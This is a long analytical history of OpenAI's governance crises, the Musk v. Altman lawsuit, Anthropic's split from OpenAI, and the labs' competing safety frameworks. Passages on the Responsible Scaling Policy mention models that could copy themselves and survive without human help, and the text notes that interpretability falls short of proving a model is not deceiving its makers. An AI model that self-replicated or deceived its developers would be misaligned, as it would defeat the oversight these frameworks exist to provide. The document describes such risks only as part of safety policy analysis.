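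### The board removes Altman, November 2023

A year later, on 17 November 2023, the directors used their authority to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever voted to remove him, then changed his mind, as Metz and Ghaffary recount. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

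The directors had the legal right to fire Altman and did not owe investors a profit. OpenAI had advertised that independence in 2019 as protection for its mission. But the directors gave the staff and the public almost no explanation, which made it hard for anyone to support them. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, so the crisis is not evidence that Altman overruled a safety decision. It does show that the board, whatever its reasons, could not replace the chief executive against the wishes of his staff and largest investor.

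In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the power to leave would matter little once OpenAI was close to AGI, but in 2023 the staff's threat to leave decided the dispute between Altman and the board. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could offer OpenAI's researchers jobs and the computers to continue their work. DeepMind's founders had faced a similar problem when they thought about leaving Google, because a legal right to run a lab is of little use without researchers and computers.

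Reuters reported that during the crisis OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the company with Anthropic, and that he declined. This was the closest thing to a test of the stop-and-assist idea, although it was not an application of the Charter clause, since nobody had found that Anthropic was about to build AGI. It suggests that people who did not own shares could at least consider a merger between rivals, but that the other lab's leaders would also have had to agree.

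### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI then moved to remove the cap. It also proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

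The reason was still competition with Google, as it had been in 2019 and in Altman's first email to Musk, ten years before the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that the restructuring was necessary to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The nonprofit may have gained or lost money by the change, depending on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as an invented figure, that investors and staff could together have taken up to $1 trillion under the old caps. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the company's value at $852 billion in May 2026. At that value, investors and staff would have taken everything under the caps and left the nonprofit nothing, whereas its 26% stake is worth about $220 billion. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would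 have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its stake would be worth only $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements would pay it the same if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

So the nonprofit did better if OpenAI turns out to be merely a very successful company. The founders had designed the cap on investors' returns for the case in which AGI makes one company fantastically rich, and the public would lose most from the cap's removal in that case. The foundation's right to appoint directors is valuable, but the directors in 2023 also had strong formal powers and still could not keep Sam Altman from returning as CEO after they fired him.

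OpenAI also shortened its stated mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version is one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. The change may mean less than it seems, because the 2018 Charter had described the mission in nearly the same words and dealt with safety in the commitments that followed.

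### Musk v. Altman

Musk had tried to stop the restructuring in court. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it but offered an early trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. She had asked why Musk put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract, and his lawyer answered that his relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear, but that Musk claimed to have made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. He dropped his fraud claims before the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. He still claimed that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had unfairly profited from it (unjust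 enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and send any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit.

Musk's own messages weakened his case on both conditions. He had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and in 2017 he had negotiated for a majority of a for-profit company. He could still argue that he had considered a change, but that the others made one after promising not to. His evidence for this was Brockman's private notes, which his side called a diary.

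Roytburg quotes several entries the judge had used in her January order. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they were turning OpenAI into a company three months later, "it was a lie". He thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". A few days later he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions".

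The notes are better evidence of motive than the emails, since Brockman was not trying to persuade anyone in them. They show that he wanted to be very rich and knew the assurance to Musk might be false. Less than three months later, he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. His concern about safety may still have been sincere, because people often want both money and a good outcome. He had also told Musk in "Honest Thoughts" that money was affecting his judgement, though he did not mention a billion dollars. The notes are selected extracts, and they reveal much more about Brockman than about Altman.

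Even with the notes, Musk had a difficult case. Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing direction, and that Musk would probably need an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Two other law professors testified that the for-profit arm had created value for the nonprofit, CBS News reported.

Much of the trial was about whether to believe Altman. Musk's lawyers reminded the jury that OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman in 2023. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," one said in closing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The defence replied that the documents and the other important witnesses supported Altman, and that none supported Musk.

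The nine jurors did not decide that question because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him the announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk had mainly asked that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

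Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. He could not appeal immediately because other claims in the case were still open, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis that follows the case to August, reports that she had not granted one and that he had not yet filed an appeal. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is part of a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

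In the remaining claims, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding other AI companies. OpenAI has countersued. MLex (2026) reported that the judge appointed a mediator in July. She had already expressed doubt about the claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

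## Anthropic's break from OpenAI, 2020–2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, about a year after Altman agreed to promote him to vice president of research. His sister Daniela and five senior colleagues left with him, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. Perrigo's 2024 *Time* profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

Both sides were polite at first. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said he had always shared its goal of responsible AI and that his group expected to do more research and less product development. Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to working with the new organization. Amodei has since given a much harsher explanation, and journalists have described years of quarrels that neither side mentioned at the time.

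### The founders' account

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. The announcement listed the team's earlier work, including on the language model GPT-3, but did not mention that they had done it at OpenAI. It did not explain the split or warn about careless rivals. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would eventually "deploy these systems in a way that benefits people" but would focus on research in the meantime.

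Several of the investors already had connections to the earlier labs. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, had invested in DeepMind. Eric Schmidt had attended the DeepMind oversight meeting at SpaceX, and Altman had once proposed Dustin Moskovitz as one of five people who would decide how OpenAI used its technology.

On the same day, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported in the Financial Times that the group had split from OpenAI because it disagreed with the company's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Matuschak's research notes, *Anthropic AI*, quote a sentence from the 2021 coverage that attributes this to "two people familiar with the split".

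The Amodeis gave their own reason for leaving OpenAI in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Daniela said the seven founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario summed up the bet as "scaling plus safety", meaning that larger models would keep getting better and that researchers should develop their safety methods on those models. He said they had been making the same bet inside OpenAI but wanted an organization devoted entirely to it. Neither criticized OpenAI when explaining why they had left.

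This is a good reason to start a research group but a weak one for Dario to leave OpenAI. He later said that he and Sutskever had largely set its research direction. In that position, he could already have made a large research bet there, unless other people's decisions were getting in the way.

In the 2022 interview, Dario also made a more modest version of the responsible-actor argument than Anthropic would later use. He said Anthropic needed large models for its research but should not be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than anyone else's. He thought models "reasonably close to state of the art" would do, and he did not claim that Anthropic had to reach AGI first. He took seriously the argument that AI might threaten humanity, but was not sure how useful it was to talk about it a lot.

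Amodei's account changed gradually. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that his group had believed in both scaling and safety "even more so than most people there". When Perrigo asked him a year later why he had left, he answered that his co-founders shared the same values and trusted one another. He declined to say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI, but one person who had spoken to him in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei had distrusted Altman and Brockman. In Perrigo's profile, Amodei also denied that Anthropic was trying to say "we're the good guys and the others are the bad guys".

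In November 2024, Amodei rejected the explanation, which the press had been giving for three years, that his group had left OpenAI because they disliked the Microsoft deal. He called it "False", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He also denied that they had objected to commercialization, pointing out that they had built GPT-3, which OpenAI sold, and that he had helped sell it. He cared about how a company did these things, and whether safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". People at OpenAI did talk that way in private. Sutskever had defended openness as useful for recruitment, and Brockman had called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

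Amodei's denial does not quite contradict the 2021 reports. He acknowledged a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal, and people can accept an investment and still fall out over what the company does with it. Kahn (2025) still gives the simpler account in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, writing that the founders left partly because OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products.

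Amodei then became more direct about OpenAI's leaders. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports him saying it is no use working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". In June 2026 he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that his group had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". The transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), records him saying that the decisive problems were distrust, dishonesty and "disturbing patterns of behavior".

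So by Amodei's account, the popular belief that he left over safety is incomplete. He might have already held the harsher view but kept quiet while Anthropic was small and hiring from the same circle as OpenAI. The account of the person who told Perrigo about his distrust in 2020 supports this. But his strongest public accusation came when it was also useful to him. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and that OpenAI followed a week later.

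### The Wall Street Journal's history of the quarrel

Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, and Berber Jin published a much longer account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. They interviewed unnamed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. They give some of Altman's and Brockman's side by describing what the two men thought or said at several points, but they don't quote either man replying on the record.

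The story starts in early 2016, when the Amodeis shared a San Francisco house with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took AI risk seriously early on. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Dario preferred to tell the government first.

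Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know what was happening. He later saw the conversation as evidence of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the difference has not lasted in that form, because Dario now warns the public about AI more than almost anyone. Dario remembers those years differently. When Chang asked what the housemates had been debating, he talked about advising Karnofsky's philanthropy on biology and health and did not mention AI.

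Dario joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The next year Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet showing what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees. Dario thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. One of those dismissed later helped found Anthropic.

A more serious disagreement followed that autumn. Dario had hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with one another and eventually with the US government. Brockman thought this could be a way to raise money, by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Selling to all of them was supposed to preserve the balance of power. Since they include Russia and China, Dario thought the plan was close to treason and considered resigning.

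This is the clearest disagreement over principle in Hagey and Jin's account. Brockman's idea made some sense for a lab that feared one group controlling AGI, but it would have armed hostile governments to prevent that. OpenAI was also short of money, and its founders were considering other unusual schemes, including a digital currency. The idea did not last long, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done, but it could still have permanently changed Dario's opinion of Brockman.

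Musk left early in 2018. Altman and Dario agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the dismissals. Dario said he would stay if the two were not in charge, and Altman promised that they would not be. Dario then learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

Altman could technically have kept both promises, since people can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without running the company. But Dario wanted to be free of the two men's authority, and that power would still have given them a good deal of it. Dario had reason to feel misled, even if Altman thought he had found a compromise that everyone could accept.

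The next fight was about language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to work on it. Dario, then research director, refused to let him. Altman took Brockman's side. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Brockman and Altman backed down.

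Dario also felt he was not getting enough credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Dario had. When Brockman asked him to check a slide, Dario was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama without him. When Dario became vice president of research, Altman told the board in a November 2019 email that Dario would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that in return he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on."

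A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela called the executive into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who had read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and Brockman at one point offered to withdraw it.

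Hagey and Jin do not say which processes Brockman meant. Daniela had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. If some of the processes were safety checks, the argument was partly about how careful OpenAI should be. But people also invent procedures to keep control, so Brockman may have had a point.

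At the end of the year, Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. These demands were about authority, and none was for a particular safety measure. He may have been asking for the independence he thought safety required, or he may have chosen terms he knew Altman would refuse. He did not ask OpenAI to give up Microsoft's money or stop selling its models, which fits his later denials.

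### Safety, trust and personal grievance

The founders were interested in safety before they fell out with Altman. Some of them had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and had worked on using human feedback to train models to do what people want. Anthropic listed both in its launch announcement, but other researchers could check this work long before the founders had a company to promote.

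There is much less evidence that they left because of an unsafe decision at OpenAI. The Decoder reports Amodei's complaint that the people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, but gives no example. Hagey and Jin accept that concerns about safety played a part, but do not describe a launch that he tried to stop. Their article has far more detail about jobs, promises and credit than about safety, although The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says that Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation.

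The complaint about trust has better support, and some of it comes from people who were not on Amodei's side. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman about their own doubts in 2017, and OpenAI's directors accused him of a lack of candour when they dismissed him in 2023. These complaints concerned different events from Amodei's, but they reached similar conclusions about Altman, which makes it harder to dismiss Amodei as a bitter former employee.

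Most of the private scenes depend on Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources, except for the November 2019 email, which they quote. Some scenes embarrass Amodei, which makes it less likely that only his friends were talking. Others describe Brockman's private thoughts, so he or someone he confided in probably contributed. But readers cannot tell which scenes have support from both camps and which come from one angry participant.

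Principle and personal conflict were hard to separate here because the claim that "we" would build AGI more safely is a claim about people's judgement and honesty. If Amodei thought Brockman reckless, keeping him away from the most powerful models was a safety measure, but he would have done the same if he simply disliked Brockman or wanted the credit. He may have had both kinds of motive. Brockman may have had mixed motives too, since he could sincerely believe in a more open company and also want a place on its most exciting project.

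Amodei had worked on the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to help a careful rival in order to avoid a race. When he and his colleagues came to distrust OpenAI's leaders, they added a competitor by starting another lab. He described this to Fridman as a "clean experiment". He thought arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and it was better to pursue your own and let others copy it if it worked. But it was a poor experiment, because Anthropic was likely to change OpenAI's behaviour, for better or worse, by competing with it.

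### Market companies and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that, according to Hagey and Jin's article, divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities that AGI would bring. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

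The memo helps explain his later statements about commerce. He accepted selling AI, since he gave the market a quarter of his ideal company, but he thought OpenAI was the wrong type of company. The journalists who wrote that he found it too commercial were therefore describing a real disagreement. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that a lab that made little money might not stay at the frontier long enough to do useful safety research.

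It is also unclear what Amodei was dividing. If he meant money, $93 million of Anthropic's first $124 million should have gone to public-good work. If he meant how much each aim should count in a decision, a harm to the public would count three times as much as an equal commercial gain, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it. He might only have meant the company's general spirit. A company that adopted the ratio without specifying what it divided could claim to be following it almost whatever it did.

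At first Anthropic was close to the memo's ideal. In early 2022 it had about 35 employees and mainly did research. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn. But the research required large models, and by 2024 he expected a frontier model to cost about $1 billion to train, eight times what Anthropic had raised in its first round. A company that studies the most powerful systems by building them needs more and more customers or investors, whatever proportion its founder had in mind.

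By then Amodei was also describing the balance between business and the public good differently. "We mostly run the business like normal," he told Perrigo, adding that Anthropic could do the right thing when its business affected people who had not agreed to it. In the memo, the public good was most of the company's purpose, but here it sounds more like a reason to interrupt business occasionally. Amodei could object that the two aims overlap, because customers want reliable models and sales can pay for safety research, but in that case the percentages were never a good way to describe the company.

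### The public benefit corporation and the Trust

Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation and did not write a ratio into its legal structure. Perrigo quotes its mission as ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". In the 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei gave the example that if Anthropic thought a language model was unsafe and delayed the product to do more research, shareholders could not sue it for failing to maximize their returns.

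She also said that if profit and public benefit conflicted, "it was legally in place that the latter one would win". This overstates the law, though she added that she was not a lawyer. The law allows the directors to put the public first but does not always require them to, and Perrigo writes that it is unclear whether the public could sue them for neglecting safety. A company that was 75% public good could use the same structure as one that was 75% market. Dario thought the structure's main value was telling investors and employees what to expect.

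A public benefit corporation also has no built-in limit on profits, whereas OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019. When the interviewer asked what Anthropic would do with a vast windfall from powerful AI, Dario said the company was working on programs to share the benefits but had nothing to announce.

Daniela said they had been lucky to find investors who supported the company's vision. Some of them came from effective altruism, but sharing the movement's ideas did not guarantee that they were reliable. Sam Bankman-Fried, who identified with the movement, invested $500 million in Anthropic through his firm FTX, about four times the size of the first round. He later went to prison for fraud, and a group of other investors bought most of FTX's stake in March 2024.

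The Long-Term Benefit Trust was a stronger safeguard because it gave people with no shares in Anthropic a say in who ran it. When Perrigo wrote about it in 2024, its members were experts in AI safety, national security and international development. They could elect and dismiss one of the company's five directors, and were due to control three of the five seats by that November. DeepMind's founders had asked Google for independent members in only three of nine seats. Investors were also represented on Anthropic's board. In 2023 the company announced that Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, had joined it in connection with a new funding round.

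Amodei argued that this arrangement let Anthropic sacrifice profit for safety without becoming unstable. The trustees choose the directors, who run the company, so removing a chief executive takes two steps. That could prevent a rushed dismissal like Altman's in 2023, but it also puts the trustees further from any decision about whether a particular model is safe. If the directors did dismiss Amodei, they might face the same trouble as OpenAI's board, because the staff could threaten to leave and the company would still need computers from Amazon and Google. Perrigo objected that a small group, answerable to nobody outside it, still held the power.

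## Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier, 2022–2026

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, according to its *Core Views*. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning* that Dario Amodei decided not to release it that summer, when the company had about 50 employees. Claude was far more powerful than anything he had seen before, and he kept it for internal safety testing to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

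By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its rule therefore seems to have been not to be the first to show the public a big advance, which would restrain it only while it was ahead. That rule matches what Amodei said in 2022 about not racing ahead.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026, that Anthropic's unreleased chatbot had prompted OpenAI to speed up the release. OpenAI was already working on a "super-assistant" and had considered launching it in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, its next language model. In mid-November Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, which one of the sources recalled as having to ship it in two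 weeks.

If the sources are right, ChatGPT came out three or four months earlier than it might have. They are anonymous and spoke more than three years later, and OpenAI would probably have launched an assistant soon anyway. But their account is awkward for Anthropic. The company had held Claude back to avoid a race, and a rumour about Claude reportedly led its closest rival to launch sooner.

Anthropic's restraint could hardly have reassured OpenAI, because Anthropic does not seem to have explained it in public until *Core Views*. OpenAI heard that a competitor had a chatbot and had no reason to assume the competitor would hold it back. In October 2023 Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who would vote to dismiss Altman the next month, co-wrote a paper that praised the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid frantic corner-cutting.

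Perrigo estimated that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Even if releasing it at the end of the summer would have caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT, the decision delayed that frenzy by only about three months. Amodei said he suspected he had done the right thing, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

### Why a safety lab would build large models

Anthropic's argument in *Core Views* starts from its founders' work on scaling laws, which showed that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more computing power, and guessed that within five years the largest models would use around 1,000 times more than GPT-3. It thought this supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It admitted that this last inference relied on intuition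 and that its staff disagreed about it.

A one-in-ten chance of human-level AI is enough reason for someone to prepare for it, but it does not show that the people preparing should also build it. For that part of its argument, Anthropic relied on its claim that researchers could study the worst dangers only in large models.

Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe, so it planned for three possibilities. If existing methods were nearly good enough, it would focus on misuse and AI's effects on society. If the problem was hard but solvable, it would look for better methods and spread them. If the problem was essentially unsolvable, it would collect evidence of that and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

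The plan is weakest in the insoluble case. Anthropic conceded that this case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems existed, and concluded that it should act as if the insoluble case might be true until it had good evidence that it wasn't. But a company that gathers its evidence by building stronger models may not get that evidence until it has built something dangerous. It would then have to convince everyone else. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he could not yet tell governments there was a clear and present danger, because "I don't think it would be credible". So the evidence has to become convincing early enough for Anthropic and its rivals to stop before the models become too dangerous to handle.

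Anthropic hoped to get earlier warning from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei compared it to "scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". In May 2024 the company announced that its researchers had found millions of "features" inside a version of Claude, each a combination of artificial neurons representing a concept, and could alter Claude's behaviour by switching them on and off. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it had promised such research and said it needed this kind of model to do it. But finding features falls far short of proving that a model is not deceiving its makers.

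Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the company had not addressed the incentives of its founders, investors and employees. Matuschak argued that all of them would face enormous pressure to go faster, and that a company that expects to resist such pressure should explain how. Matuschak also found no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. These objections are mostly fair. Anthropic did list competitive races among the dangers of rapid progress, and it said that worries about speeding up progress shaped its governance, but it did not discuss how OpenAI or Google would respond to a well-funded new competitor.

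### What Anthropic told investors

A month after *Core Views*, AIwire (2023) reported, based on documents obtained by TechCrunch, that Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In its pitch to investors, Anthropic wrote that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that it believed the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

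This can be reconciled with *Core Views*, where Anthropic had written that AI was beginning to help with AI research, which could speed up progress further. If so, the companies with the best models will improve the fastest, and a safety lab that falls behind may never catch up. "Anyone" may also have meant new companies, in which case Anthropic only needed to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

But the pitch made the argument much more urgent. *Core Views* gave Anthropic a reason to be near the frontier. If no one could catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had a reason to be among them by then, and so did every rival that agreed with the forecast. Investors would also have cared about a permanent lead mainly because it would be valuable, whether or not Anthropic used it carefully. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million from investors including Google,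 and Amodei described the company's mission as research and products that "put safety at the frontier".

Anthropic's own history counts against the pitch's forecast that no one would catch the leaders of 2026. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and the positions changed in late 2025, when it released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code. A company that had missed the start of the boom could still catch up, though this doesn't settle whether anyone will catch the 2026 leaders.

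Anthropic also stopped holding back models that were ahead of everyone else's. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which Perrigo described as by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Two years earlier, Amodei had said that models reasonably close to the best would be enough. He and his senior staff saw no contradiction, because they still thought that safety research required powerful models. That is a reason to build Claude 3, but the obvious reason to sell it as well is the cost of training. Amodei put that cost at between $30 million and $300 million, and Perrigo noted that if the trend continued, models two generations later would cost about $10 billion.

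### The race to the top

Anthropic also competed in the market to change how its rivals behaved. Amodei called this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would adopt a safety practice, its rivals would copy it, and standards would rise across the industry. He hoped governments would eventually turn the practices into law.

People can test the claim that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful, but similar policies at several companies are not enough to confirm it. The rivals must have acted after Anthropic and because of it, and they must have become more careful in practice.

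Amodei used the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain the problem he wanted to solve. Suppose two AI companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by rushing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both rush and earn 2 each. Now suppose customers, staff or regulators reward careful companies with an extra amount, *b*. A careful company then earns 3 + *b* if its rival is careful and 1 + *b* if its rival rushes. If *b* is greater than 1, each company earns more by being careful in both cases.

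So setting a good example is not enough, because it changes the payoffs only if somebody rewards it. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". In the payoff example, he was betting that *b* would be large.

If customers choose Anthropic because it is safer, though, it loses that advantage when its rivals catch up on safety. In 2024 Amodei said he was trying to help every company be "the good guy", and he may sincerely want that. But by 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, people inside Anthropic understood that its brand strategy was to present the company as the "healthy alternative", and Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies.

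### Three safety frameworks

The best evidence for a race to the top is a set of policies that the three companies published between September 2023 and May 2024. Anthropic (2023) published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023.

Anthropic modelled the RSP loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to someone making a biological weapon, for example. An ASL-3 model would either substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands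 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter tests before release.

Anthropic promised to test a model during training each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in technique. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times its current effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that had just passed one test should not be able to reach that level before the next. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

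OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months later. OpenAI said it would rate models from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons, and release one only if the remaining risk was medium or lower. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might do severe harm without extra protection, and the company aimed to have it working by early 2025.

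The order in which the three policies appeared fits Anthropic's claim, and they are too similar for coincidence. All of them tied stronger safeguards to tests for specific dangerous abilities. They also all timed those tests by growth in effective compute, which was an uncommon measure. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, OpenAI after every twofold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. On this measure, OpenAI promised to test more often than Anthropic, which is how a race to the top is supposed to work, but Google DeepMind promised to test less often.

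Still, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted a similar framework even if Anthropic had not existed. Anthropic credited the basic framework to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals (later METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was developing the idea for the whole industry.

Governments were also pushing AI companies to make safety commitments. In July 2023 Anthropic and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that overlapped with the RSP's requirements for existing models. The British government then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit that November. Anthropic did so in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* explained the policy to the other participants. Google DeepMind published its framework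 four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write such policies.

Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that the companies may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they faced similar pressure from regulators, and that this makes the race to the top harder to disprove than it looks. The warning is fair, but regulatory pressure and Anthropic's example can work together. A government that asks for safety policies gets them sooner when one company has already written one, and competitors find it harder to call the request impractical. Anthropic probably led the other companies to adopt frameworks earlier and to model them more closely on its own, but it is much less clear that they would have adopted none without it.

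The policies also did not necessarily make the companies more careful, because each company wrote its own thresholds, ran its own tests and could change the rules. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Perrigo in 2024 that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" unless governments backed it with regulation.

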